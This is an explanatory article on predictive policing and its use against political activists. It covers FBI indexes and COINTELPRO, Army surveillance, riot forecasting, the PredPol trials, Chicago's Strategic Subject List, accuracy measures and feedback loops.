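# Predictive policing and the monitoring of political activists

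## What predictive policing is and how it reaches activists

Predictive policing is the use of data analysis to estimate where and when offences will happen, or who will commit them, so that police can act beforehand. American police departments have used such tools since at least the 1990s, according to the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024). The early tools were mostly maps on which analysts plotted past crimes to find the few streets where they clustered ("hot spots") and send patrols there. By 2008, about 90 per cent of American agencies did some version of this. Later software added statistical models and more kinds of data, though as of 2024 most of what the Justice Department counts as artificial intelligence in criminal justice was still conventional statistics, such as regression.

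Nearly all research on predictive policing concerns street crime. Predictive policing also affects political activists because the same methods work on any kind of record, and protests leave many, such as arrest records, posts, photographs, and sightings of cars parked near a square.

Supporters of predictive policing want police to prevent violence instead of arriving after it, and to put a limited number of officers where they will do the most good. The National Institute of Justice's *Overview of Predictive Policing* (2014) describes a shift from reacting to crimes to anticipating them, and the UK government has made much the same case for a crime map it is funding. Critics fear that police will treat lawful politics as suspicious, so that joining a group or going to a march counts towards a score, and that some people will stay at home as a result (a chilling effect). The Electronic Frontier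 Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that wants bans on the practice, objects to the word "predictive". Its public guide, *Predictive policing*, argues that police cannot see the future, but make assumptions about people and places and then put them under scrutiny.

A system's output is a more reliable guide to what it does than its name. At a 2024 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the criminologist David Weisburd said that predictive policing has no precise definition and that people often avoid the term even for systems that fit it, preferring "automated", "dynamic" or "data-driven". In Britain, the Ministry of Justice reportedly began a Homicide Prevention Project that is now called "sharing data to improve risk assessment". *Police.AI*, from the London security think tank RUSI, calls the change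 euphemistic.

### Places, people and events

Most accounts of predictive policing recognise two kinds of prediction, those about places and those about people. The Justice Department makes this distinction, as does *To police the future, from data to deployment* (Allen, 2026), a doctoral thesis on British police work. In 2014, the National Institute of Justice also included predictions about groups and incidents. This broader account is more useful for understanding how predictive policing affects activists, because much of the forecasting that affects them concerns events.

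Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely. It works because some crime is repeated nearby. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe of Temple University found that two weeks after a shooting, the likelihood of another within 400 feet was 33 per cent higher. British police now have maps that mark knife-crime hot spots to within 0.1 square kilometres, a square roughly 300 metres on a side, according to the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*. These maps show past crime, and they become predictions when a commander sends patrols on the assumption that the pattern will continue. Place-based tools don't identify individuals. They reach activists mainly through location, because a march may cross a marked square or the model may use the march as an input. One American vendor, SoundThinking, lists "upcoming events" among the data it uses, along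 with weather and the locations of liquor shops.

Person-based prediction uses a score or label to estimate how likely a named individual is to offend or become a victim, and usually produces a list of names. It is based on the finding that a small number of people account for a large share of violent crime. Scott Mourtgos, of the Salt Lake City police and the University of South Carolina, told the National Academies workshop that departments use it much less than place-based prediction. It is more serious for an activist, however, because the suspicion is tied to them personally, wherever they go.

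Event forecasting means predicting that a protest, riot or strike will occur at a given place and date. Unlike the other two types, it often predicts something that is not an offence, because most protests are lawful. Police can use a forecast to close a road and keep rival crowds apart, or to visit the organisers the day before. The forecast does not need to include names, but the posts and announcements it is based on usually contain them.

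### Predicting, identifying and recording

Much of the technology that people call predictive identifies people or keeps records rather than forecasting future events. Face recognition identifies someone by comparing a face in a photograph or video with stored faces. An IMSI catcher picks up the identities of nearby mobile phones, which helps to establish who was in a place at a given time. Number-plate readers that photograph each passing car and store its plate with a time and location mainly keep records, as do arrest databases.

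Official usage does not always separate predicting crimes from solving them. *Predictive Policing*, a 2013 guide for police departments from the research organisation RAND, included statistical methods for solving past crimes in its definition. It sorted the field into four groups of methods, for predicting crimes, offenders, victims and "perpetrators' identities". The last group is used to identify who committed a crime that has already happened, for example by searching plate-reader data from around the scene, which RAND compared to the board game Clue. The US Department of Justice puts face recognition and plate readers in a separate chapter from predictive policing. That seems better, because the two kinds of tool make different kinds of mistake. If software matches a face to the wrong person, evidence can reveal the error, for example by showing that the person was somewhere else. The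 department knew of seven publicly reported mistaken arrests associated with face recognition, almost all of Black people. It is harder to show that someone was wrongly labelled a future offender, because if nothing happens, the police can always say that their attention deterred the offence or that it is still to come.

Predictions are made from records and identifications, which can also harm protesters without any prediction. In November 2025 EFF published an analysis of logs from Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras photograph every passing car and upload its plate, colour, make and model to a shared database. The logs covered more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests, and officers often typed only "protest" in the field for the search reason. In March 2025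 police in Lubbock, Texas, searched for one Tennessee plate across 5,966 camera networks and gave the reason as "protest veh". The date matches that of a rally about immigration policy and mental health. Three agencies ran dozens of searches aimed at Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that uses civil disobedience.

Some of these searches probably had a good reason. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 of them after a tip about someone causing harm during protests. EFF, which wants the cameras shut down, accepts that others may have concerned real crimes, though in most cases the officer named no offence. But the true number of protest-related searches could be much higher, because EFF could count only those in which an officer had mentioned a protest or something close to it, and about a fifth of all the searches it reviewed gave a reason as vague as "investigation". In all of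 these searches, officers were looking up where cars had been, not making predictions.

*How predictive policing can be used at protests* (2021), a guide for British protesters from the campaign group Privacy International, describes how police can identify people through face recognition, phone location or shared photographs, add them to a database or watchlist (a list of people marked for extra scrutiny), and feed the resulting profiles into predictive tools. The guide documents no particular case, but each step is ordinary practice somewhere.

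### From a sit-in to a score

Helen is an invented activist in an American city. In March police arrest her at a sit-in in a bank lobby, and prosecutors later drop the trespass charge. Over the spring she posts about the campaign, mostly dates and slogans, though one post is angry. In June a camera photographs her car two streets from a rally.

By this point the data has already been collected, for three different reasons. The arrest is on file because an officer chose to make it. Another officer might have walked her to the door, and the US Department of Justice notes that such discretion shapes the data. Her posts are on file because they contained the campaign's name and the police pay for social-media monitoring, which is the collection and analysis of posts and accounts, usually with commercial software. Her plate is on file because the camera stores every plate.

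The three records sit in separate systems, under a legal name, a username and a plate number, so somebody has to link them. Vehicle registration links the plate to a name. Face recognition may match Helen's profile picture to the booking photograph from March. RAND calls this work data fusion and warns that it is often difficult. Mistakes at this stage carry into every later one. If the camera misread a character on the plate, or Helen's sister had borrowed the car, the file wrongly places Helen at a rally.

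Scoring starts with a human decision about what the score should estimate. It could be the chance of violence, of any arrest, or of an arrest at a protest, and Helen's chances differ a lot among these. The simplest method is then to add up points. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that a list the Los Angeles police once used gave five points for certain offences or affiliations and one for each contact with police. Under a hypothetical rule like this, Helen might get five points for her arrest and five more if the department counts her group as an affiliation of concern. The arrest could count even though the charge was dropped. Chicago's list, for example, raised people's scores for arrests that never led to a conviction.

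A statistical model instead uses a large set of past cases with known outcomes to estimate how strongly each factor was associated with the outcome, then calculates a percentage for Helen. If people who went to rallies were arrested more often in the past, the model will treat attendance as a risk factor, even if nobody decided that going to rallies is suspicious. Those people may well have been arrested more often simply because police were at the rallies.

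Someone has to choose the score that puts a person on the list. Helen has ten points, so she is on it if the threshold is ten but not if it is eleven. A lower threshold catches more of the people who will go on to offend, but it also flags more of the people who won't. Whoever sets it has to judge whether it is worse to miss the first group or to flag the second.

The police then decide whether and how to act. According to the US Department of Justice, existing tools neither recommend a response nor evaluate it, and officers in Los Angeles and Chicago had no clear instructions about what to do with the names. The police might ignore Helen, read her posts every week, set an alert on her license plate, knock on her door, or stop her on the way to the next march. Some departments show officers a "threat score" before an encounter so that they can be careful, but Mourtgos pointed out that an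 officer who expects danger may escalate the encounter.

Suppose an officer stops Helen's car in July, finds nothing and lets her go. The stop counts as a police contact and raises her score by one point to eleven, although she has done nothing since June except drive. This is a feedback loop, in which predictions direct police attention, that attention creates records, and those records shape later predictions. A friend who holds the same opinions and went to the same rally by bus still has no file.

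### Four measures of accuracy

How far anyone should trust a flag like Helen's is a matter of counting, and an ordinary crime example shows how the counting goes. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, using records of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had published. The question was whether a "high risk" flag picked out those whom police later arrested for a violent offence. Pollanen reports percentages, which imply roughly these numbers of people:

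| | Later violent arrest | No later violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "high risk" | 325 | 361 | 686 |
| Not flagged | 496 | 3,561 | 4,057 |
| Total | 821 | 3,922 | 4,743 |

The *base rate* is the share of the population that will do the thing being predicted, here 821 of 4,743, or 17.3 per cent. *Sensitivity* is the share of those people that the system flags, here 325 of 821, or 39.6 per cent. The *false positive rate* is the share of everyone else that the system flags, here 361 of 3,922, or 9.2 per cent. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who will do the thing predicted, here 325 of 686, or 47 per cent.

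The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse. More than half of the flags were wrong, although a false positive rate of 9.2 per cent could be misread as meaning that about one in eleven was. People who stayed out of trouble outnumbered the others by nearly five to one, so the small share of them who were flagged came to more people than the larger share of the others. The positive predictive value is what matters for a flagged person, and it drops as the predicted act gets rarer if sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same.

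*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's file on reoffending of any kind contains too large a share of reoffenders, which raises the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This kind of error changes the base rate and the positive predictive value but barely affects the false positive rate. If the file on violent offences has the same fault, the true share of correct flags is below 47 per cent.

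The table's column headings raise a harder problem, because nobody has a list of who actually committed violence, only of whom the police arrested for it. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made this point to the National Academies workshop. She said that a tool is supposed to estimate the risk of committing a crime, but it can be checked only against crimes that police know about. This gap matters more for protest than for burglary, and can account for most of the result, because police decide on the day whether a sit-in ends in arrests or in a request to leave. Suppose Helen's score is meant to estimate her risk of arrest at a protest. If officers who have seen the score watch her at the next protest and arrest her for blocking a door, she is counted in the top left-hand cell of the table as a correct prediction.

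## American files on activists and riot forecasts, 1956–1976

Before police departments had software to score people, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) used judgement to decide which activists were dangerous and kept their names on index cards. Its main list, the Security Index, named the people agents would detain in a national emergency.

### The Security Index and the list of agitators

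*FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1976), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO) for Congress, traces the index to a "custodial detention" list that the FBI began in 1939. In 1943 the Attorney General told the FBI that no law justified such a list, but the FBI kept it under a new name. Congress supplied a legal basis in 1950 with the Emergency Detention Act, which let the government, in a crisis, detain people who could reasonably be expected to commit espionage or sabotage, or to conspire to do so. The index was therefore a form of person-based prediction, although nobody calculated a probability.

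By August 1970 the FBI could add a person to the list for having belonged to a "basic revolutionary organization" within the past five years or having led one of its front groups within the past three. It could also add people with revolutionary beliefs if there was evidence that they were willing to interfere with national defence. The FBI's manual told agents to add any witness who invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, when an official body asked about membership of a subversive organisation. The head of a field office proposed each name, FBI headquarters reviewed it, and the Justice Department gave final approval. Agents then had to keep track of where everyone on the list lived and worked, checking the addresses of the highest-priority people every three months and of everyone else once a year.

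The index held about 26,000 names in November 1954 and about 12,900 eleven months later. The FBI had changed the criteria in between, which probably explains the drop better than any change in how dangerous the people were. A second list, the Reserve Index, covered people whom the FBI would investigate in an emergency but not detain. It had a special section for teachers, entertainers, lawyers, doctors and others who might influence the public.

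No president ordered the detentions, and Congress repealed the act in 1971. Detention would have been a poor test of the predictions, because people in custody have little chance to commit sabotage. With the Justice Department's approval, the FBI replaced the Security Index with an Administrative Index. The new index had more than 12,000 names until the FBI limited it to people who were "currently dangerous", which reduced it to 1,250 by November 1975.

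On August 1, 1967, after a summer of riots in American cities, the presidential commission investigating them asked the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, whether the FBI could identify the people whose words and actions were creating the atmosphere for disorder. In response, the FBI created the Rabble-Rouser Index three days later, for people with a "propensity for fomenting disorders". The index gave agents a short summary of each person's activities and had no role in detention. At first it covered only nationally prominent people, but by November the FBI was adding local activists. Its categories included civil rights organisations, Black nationalists, right-wing groups and "anti-Vietnam". The FBI renamed it the Agitator Index in March 1968, when it had about 250 names, and by October 1970 it had 1,131.

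In the early 1970s the FBI also used computers to find people it already suspected. Its Stop Index held nearly 4,300 names. Whenever local police queried the national crime database about someone on the index, the FBI learned where that person was, without telling the police why it was interested. Another program processed 83,913 telephone numbers and linked 6,401 of them to groups that the FBI considered revolutionary or extremist. Neither program was designed to predict what people would do. The FBI had shut both down by 1975, partly because they had produced too few results.

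### COINTELPRO

For some activists, being listed led to more than surveillance. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", in which agents secretly tried to disrupt political groups and discredit their members. In an internal memorandum, the FBI told agents to investigate the plans, weaknesses and personal lives of activists it called "Key Black Extremists" to "neutralize" them.

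A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the FBI's COINTELPRO programme in 1975 and 1976. This was the first substantial inquiry by Congress into FBI domestic intelligence, according to the committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls the programme's name, short for "counterintelligence program", a misnomer for covert action at home. The committee listed preventing violence among the programme's purposes, but also "maintaining the existing social and political order".

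Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO* quotes the committee's conclusion that the FBI had run "a sophisticated vigilante operation" against free speech and association. The FBI's theory was that keeping dangerous groups from growing, and dangerous ideas from spreading, would deter violence. To apply it, agents had to predict which opinions would lead to violence. The committee thought many of the techniques would have been intolerable in a democracy even if every target had been involved in violence.

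### The Army's data bank and the New York index

The Army also collected information on activists. Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, exposed the programme in *The Washington Monthly* in January 1970. While still in the Army, he had noticed a stack of computer punch cards about American citizens, most of whom had done little more than attend talks, church meetings or other gatherings (Common Dreams, 2020). *The New York Times* turned the article down, but 41 other newspapers later carried it.

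According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970), the Army's programme began in 1965, grew greatly after the 1967 riots and had files on millions of people. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court described how the Army gathered information, mostly from newspapers and other publications, on public activities that it thought had some potential for disorder. Agents also went to public meetings and recorded who had organised them, who spoke, roughly how many people came and whether there was trouble. The reports went to Fort Holabird in Maryland, which stored them in a computer and sent them to major Army posts. The Army also shared information with the FBI, the CIA and local police, as The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* recounts, much as fusion centres pool intelligence today.

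The Army's monitoring of activists was mainly record-keeping, but it began with a forecast, because someone had to judge which meetings might lead to disorder. The Army had a reason to want the information, since the president had sent troops into Detroit in 1967 and soldiers entering an unfamiliar city may use less force if they know what to expect. But maps and the names of local officials would prepare them much better than lists of speakers at peaceful meetings.

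City police also kept files. The New York police department's Bureau of Special Services opened about 1,000 political investigations a year in the 1960s, according to the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that was itself a target. By 1968 the bureau's index had more than a million entries.

### Forecasting riots by computer

In 1967 and 1968 the Simulmatics Corporation tried to build a machine for predicting race riots, according to The Tribune's *Forgotten data firm that invented future*. The company had become famous for computer simulations of voters that seemed to help John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960. GPB's *If Then*, a review of the historian Jill Lepore's 2020 book of that name, quotes her description of the company's "People Machine" as a program to "predict and manipulate human behavior".

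In February 1968, Simulmatics gave the riot commission a count of television scenes. *News Media Coverage of the 1967 Urban Riots* (Chaneles, 1968) tallied what network and local stations had shown of the disorders. The Detroit coverage, for example, included 159 appearances of the aftermath or of normal activity, 126 of efforts to control or contain the riot, and 53 of arrests. The commission could use the tally to judge how the media had behaved, but it covered only past riots and made no forecasts. Simulmatics filed for bankruptcy in 1970, but Lepore, quoted by Digital Trends, writes that "the fantasy of computer-aided riot prediction endured".

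A different contractor did produce a forecast for the Army. Rae (1969), in *Civil-Disorder-Indicator Studies*, tried to estimate which metropolitan areas were most likely to have riots. Rae collected data on 170 disorders from 1967 and found that almost all of them were in metropolitan areas whose main city was at least about 5 per cent Black. Above that level, 69 of the 100 areas outside the South had a disorder, compared with 15 of the 68 in the South.

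Rae then looked for something that would separate the riskier areas from the rest, and settled on the total annual payroll in manufacturing. The reasoning was that frustration depended on the gap between Black and white incomes, and that this gap tended to be wider where total pay was higher. Rae did not think that payrolls caused riots. For the South, the expected number of disorders in a year was

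r = 0.293x

where x is the payroll in hundreds of millions of dollars. If riots happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − e^(−r). Atlanta, Dallas and Houston were in a group with payrolls of around $600 million, so r was about 1.8 and the chance of a disorder was a little over 80 per cent.

The formula could only forecast whether a place would have a riot in a given year. It could not forecast riots for a particular day, which modern event forecasting attempts to do. It was also based on data from a single year, as Rae acknowledged, and a high percentage of correct predictions was easy to reach when riots were so common. Outside the South, anyone who predicted a disorder in all 100 of those areas would have been right 69 times in 1967 without any payroll data. Riots are also not independent of one another. After the assassination of Martin Luther King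 in April 1968, they broke out in many cities within days.

A larger problem was that Rae did not count bombings of Black homes and churches, or white harassment of civil rights marchers, as disorders unless Black people had retaliated violently. A town where white people bombed a Black church could therefore count as peaceful, and the model could learn to predict only the kinds of violence that Rae had included.

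Rae also described a study by the Lemberg Center for the Study of Violence that showed how hard it was to distinguish riot-prone cities from others. The researchers paired three cities that had rioted in 1966 with three similar ones that had not, hoping to find differences in attitudes that explained the riots. They found high dissatisfaction in all six. The three quiet cities, Pittsburgh, Akron and San Francisco, later had riots too.

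### How often the FBI's suspicions proved useful

For its 1976 review of the FBI, GAO drew a random sample of 898 cases from the 19,659 domestic intelligence cases that ten field offices had acted on in 1974. Of the sampled cases, 797 concerned individuals. The Attorney General refused GAO proper access to the investigative files, so GAO could not guarantee that its findings were complete.

GAO graded the evidence the FBI had used to open each case on an individual, then checked whether the investigation had shown that the person led or belonged to a suspect group, or was prone to violence.

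| Evidence at the start | Cases | Shown to be a leader, member or violence-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 263 | 81% |
| Medium | 263 | 49% |
| Soft | 271 | 12% |

Overall, the FBI confirmed its suspicion in 374 cases, or 47 per cent, though this usually meant only that the person belonged to a group. In another 374 cases it found no link to any group, yet in about a fifth of those it passed information about the person to other agencies.

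The FBI referred 24 of the 797 cases (3 per cent) for prosecution, of which 10 were prosecuted and 8 ended in conviction. The referrals were for ordinary crimes such as assault or lying on a passport application, though one man had bombed a theatre. None was for the internal-security offences the FBI was supposedly investigating.

The FBI learned of activists' plans in advance just as rarely, in 17 cases, or about 2 per cent. These cases produced 29 warnings, at least 15 of them about apparently illegal or violent acts, including a plan to ambush police. Others concerned lawful protest, such as a plan to embarrass a foreign ambassador with questions at a college. GAO could rarely find out what happened after a warning, though it did record that the bridge in one alleged bombing plot was still standing.

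The FBI opened many cases to learn about a group, not because it expected a particular person to be violent, so the other 98 per cent cannot be called false alarms in the strict sense. Because GAO looked only at people whom the FBI had investigated, its sample also cannot give the sensitivity or false positive rate of the FBI's methods. It does show that the investigations seldom gave warning of violence.

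The FBI objected that some of the warnings may have saved lives, and asked how anyone could put a value on that. It also said that most advance information would be in its files on organisations. GAO had sampled 101 cases on organisations and other matters and found 119 pieces of advance information, 14 about potentially violent events and the rest about speeches, meetings and peaceful demonstrations. GAO accepted that surveillance might have prevented violence just by existing, a benefit its figures could not measure.

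### A chill is not enough to sue

Arlo Tatum and other activists sued over the Army programme after Pyle's article appeared. They argued that the existence of the files discouraged people from exercising their rights to speech and protest. In *Laird v. Tatum*, the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a subjective "chill" could not substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". Without such harm, the activists had no standing, or right to bring the case. Burger thought a ruling for them would make judges permanent supervisors of the executive, a job that belonged to Congress.

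Burger also doubted whether the activists had suffered any chill themselves, because their lawyer had admitted in court that they were "not people, obviously, who are cowed and chilled". The lawyer said they represented millions who were less brave. The problem with Burger's reasoning is that people too frightened to attend a meeting are unlikely to sue the Army.

Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Thurgood Marshall, and argued that no law allowed the Army to watch civilians. Douglas also thought the injury was real. Senator Sam Ervin had found that the Army put unverified gossip from its disturbance reports into the files of people applying for security clearances, which could cost them jobs. Douglas wrote that if people had to lose a job before they could sue, surveillance would in practice be immune from the courts.

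The justices disagreed about the size of the programme. Burger noted that the Army had about 1,000 intelligence agents in the field, who spent 94 per cent of their time on other work. Douglas called the surveillance "massive and comprehensive" and described agents infiltrating groups and posing as journalists. The case never went to trial, so the matter was never settled. By the time the justices ruled, the Army had cut back the programme and said it had destroyed the data bank, apart from a copy kept for the lawsuit.

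### The Levi guidelines and the argument after 2001

The Justice Department set limits on the FBI in guidelines issued by Attorney General Edward Levi, which took effect on April 5, 1976. To open a full domestic security investigation, the FBI now needed specific facts suggesting that a person or group was, or might be, involved in force or violence that broke federal law. Radical opinions alone were no longer enough. The department also had to review ongoing investigations.

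GAO's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Conduct of Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1977) reported that the number of people and groups under investigation had fallen substantially. GAO's *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (1977) found that only 10 of 319 sampled cases, about 3 per cent, had given warning of violence, helped to solve a related crime or uncovered items apparently meant for use in a crime. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2 per cent of 1974, because GAO was now counting different kinds of success. But the guidelines had reduced the number of people under investigation without an obvious loss of useful results.

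After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft and others argued that limits of this kind had made FBI agents wait for signs of a crime when they should have been looking for threats, and had kept them from visiting public places or searching the web as freely as anyone else could. Ashcroft loosened the rules in May 2002. The argument has some force, since agents who need evidence of violence before they can investigate will miss people who have not yet left any. But the Levi guidelines do little to explain the attacks, because separate rules governed investigations of foreign terrorist groups such as al-Qaeda. The FBI's earlier record also gives little reason to think that watching more people would by itself produce many more warnings.

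*The New York Times* reported that Ashcroft's rules were constitutional under *Laird v. Tatum*. Tatum's lawyer, Frank Askin, replied in *Legal Times* (2002) that the Court had ruled only that the plaintiffs lacked standing and had never found the Army's surveillance lawful.

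## Crime prediction in Los Angeles and Chicago

Around 2010, police in Los Angeles and Chicago began working on systems to forecast ordinary crime from their existing computer records of reports and arrests. Los Angeles used PredPol, a place-based system that predicted burglary and car crime. Chicago used the Strategic Subject List, a person-based system that scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Neither city designed its system for use on activists, but researchers tested both in the field, and those tests are better evidence of what police forecasts can achieve than the FBI's indexes or Rae's riot formula.

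### How PredPol worked

PredPol came out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. It became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an evidence review by the R Street Institute, a think tank. The company later changed its name to Geolitica.

The idea comes from seismology. After an earthquake, aftershocks are more likely nearby for a while, and after a burglary the same is true of further burglaries. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided the map into boxes 150 metres on a side, roughly a city block, and estimated the rate of crime in each one:

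λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the box at time t. The first term, μ, is the background rate, which reflects how much crime the box tends to have anyway. The sum covers every earlier crime in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime immediately raises the rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. In total, each crime leads to θ further crimes on average.

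In an invented example, a quiet block has a background rate of 0.01 crimes per day, or one every 100 days, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1. Right after a burglary, the rate triples to 0.03. It falls to about 0.02 after a week and is almost back to normal after a month. A block with a background rate of 0.04 would rank higher throughout, even without a recent burglary.

To estimate μ, θ and ω, the software starts with a guess and uses it to calculate, for each crime on record, the probability that an earlier crime triggered it. It then uses those probabilities to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. In the trials it did this at 4 a.m. every day with the past 365 days of crime reports, then put the 20 highest-ranked boxes on a map. Officers received the map at roll call and were told to use any spare time to "get in the box" and police what they saw. Commanders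 let them choose their tactics.

The boxes moved less than one might expect from a model based on aftershocks. In one Los Angeles division, 97 per cent of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62 per cent were still there after a month, compared with 27 and 3 per cent of a human analyst's boxes. Much of the software's advantage may therefore have come from selecting the same high-crime blocks each day while analysts followed the latest crimes. Mohler and colleagues compared the software's accuracy with that of maps of the past three and seven days' crimes, but not with a simple count of the past year's crimes, so the trial does not show how much the aftershock term added.

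### What the field trials found

To measure accuracy, Mohler and colleagues had the software and an analyst each mark 20 boxes on a map for every 12-hour shift. They counted how many of the area's crimes fell inside a map's boxes only when officers were not using that map, because patrols might have prevented some crimes. Officers in Kent, England, never received the maps, so the trial there tested only accuracy.

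| Police division | Crimes inside software's boxes | Crimes inside analyst's boxes | Crimes inside random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These percentages are a kind of sensitivity, the share of crimes that happened inside the marked boxes. The share of boxes in which a crime happened was much lower. In Southwest, the software marked about 4,700 boxes over 117 days, and 46 crimes happened inside them, so at most one box in a hundred contained a crime.

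In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared about 23,600 of Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes on record there, and fewer than one in 200 matched. This is a poor result, but the rate in Southwest was only about twice as high, in a trial that two of PredPol's founders helped to run. Burglary on any one block in any one shift is so rare that an officer who goes to a well-chosen box will nearly always find nothing.

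A trial in three Los Angeles police divisions tested whether the maps reduced crime. Each day, officers received either the software's map or an analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. On software days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes marked on the map was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that meant 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a fall of 7.4 per cent. The fall on analyst days was about half as large and not statistically significant.

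Five of the seven authors had a role in PredPol, two as founders and three as advisers. Two of the seven, Brantingham and Mohler, later acknowledged with Valasik in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software's maps had cut crime more than the analysts' maps.

The 7.4 per cent figure is also uncertain because it comes from comparing days with more patrol time to days with less, and nobody assigned patrol time at random. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and a day with many crimes may have left them less time to do so, which would make the patrols look more effective than they were. The researchers did randomise which days used the software's maps and which used an analyst's. The Foothill division had 346 burglaries and car crimes on the 62 software days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. Officers patrolled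 boxes on both kinds of day, so the patrols may still have prevented crime, but a difference of a few per cent between the two kinds of map would be hard to detect in numbers this small.

Other trials had the same difficulty. In Shreveport, Louisiana, RAND ran a randomised test of a model that the police department had built, and found no meaningful drop in property crime compared with ordinary hot-spot policing. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) lists the Shreveport researchers' explanations: the idea may not work, there may have been too little data to detect an effect, or some commands may not have carried out the programme properly. In a randomised experiment in Philadelphia, property crime in the predicted squares was 31 per cent lower than expected when officers patrolled in marked cars, but the result was not statistically significant because so few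 crimes happen in such small areas during one shift.

An earlier experiment in Philadelphia, without predictive software, had a clearer result. The police ranked 120 hot spots by their crimes over the previous three years and put foot patrols in 60 of them for 16 hours a day, five days a week. These had 23 per cent fewer crimes than the other 60. There is therefore fairly good evidence that police can reduce crime by standing in the right places, but much less evidence that complicated software finds better places. A 2024 review cited by the R Street Institute screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strongest standard of evidence.

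### Chicago's list

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the South Side, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel had no record of violence and no recent contact with the police. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) explains that he was one of about 400 people on what the department called its "heat list", the first version of the Strategic Subject List.

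For that version, a statistical model used records of who had been arrested together to pick out 426 people at high risk of gun violence. The reasoning was that violence spreads through groups of acquaintances, so a person's associates may reveal a risk that doesn't appear in their own record. Headquarters sent the names to district commanders and let them decide what to do.

The later version scored people from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being a "party to violence", a category that covered both shooters and victims. *Chicago Police We Know Who's Most Likely to Be Shot* (2016), from the gun-rights magazine America's 1st Freedom, listed arrests, shootings and gang affiliations among the inputs. Police and outreach workers used the scores to choose people for "custom notifications", visits like McDaniel's that could include an offer of help. But the Daily Herald reported that the scores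 also appeared in arrest records and that police used them to pick targets for raids.

Combining shooters and victims in one score makes statistical sense if the same people tend to be both. But the score is a poor guide to action, because an officer cannot tell from a score of 450 whether someone may need protection from being shot or may need to be stopped from shooting.

Saunders and colleagues at RAND evaluated the 2013 pilot. They could not randomise, so they compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. The list had no visible effect on the number of homicides in the city, and people on it were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had treated the list as leads for solving cases. If so, the police were using a forecast to identify suspects, and each such arrest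 would also have made the forecast look more accurate.

The department replied that RAND had evaluated "a very early version" of the list, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That was a fair objection, because the later model was different. But a better model would not have fixed one of the main problems RAND found, which was about the officers. Saunders told Chicago magazine that police in the field got little training in how to use the list or what it meant.

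Supporters could also cite a 2016 report in America's 1st Freedom that more than 70 per cent of people shot in Chicago so far that year were on the list, as were more than 80 per cent of those arrested in connection with shootings. The second figure is weak evidence if officers were using the list to decide whom to arrest. The first is more impressive, but by 2016 more than 280,000 people, about a tenth of the city, had scores high enough to interest the police. Chicago had 773 homicides that year, so the list could include most of the victims and still be wrong about nearly everyone on it.

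### Two districts and one patrol

The feedback loop that raised Helen's score can also affect whole districts. Suppose two districts, Eastside and Westside, have the same amount of crime. Police have 60 crimes on file from Eastside and 40 from Westside, only because they used to spend more time in Eastside. Each day the software sends one patrol to one of the districts, dividing the days in proportion to the crimes on file, so over the next 100 days the patrol spends 60 days in Eastside and 40 in Westside. If officers find a crime on one day in ten, they add six crimes to Eastside's file and four to Westside's.

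The totals are now 66 and 44, still a split of 60 per cent to 40. The forecast looks accurate because 60 per cent of the new crimes were found in Eastside, as predicted, and no one will ever be able to tell from the files that the two districts are the same.

A small real difference in crime between two districts can eventually send every patrol to one of them. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled police files as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. The colour of a ball drawn at random decides where the next patrol goes, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Suppose officers find crime on 10 per cent of visits to Eastside and 11 per cent of visits to Westside. If patrols were proportional to crime, Westside would get about 52 per cent of them. But each crime found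 there makes the next patrol there more likely, and Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run Westside gets all the patrols.

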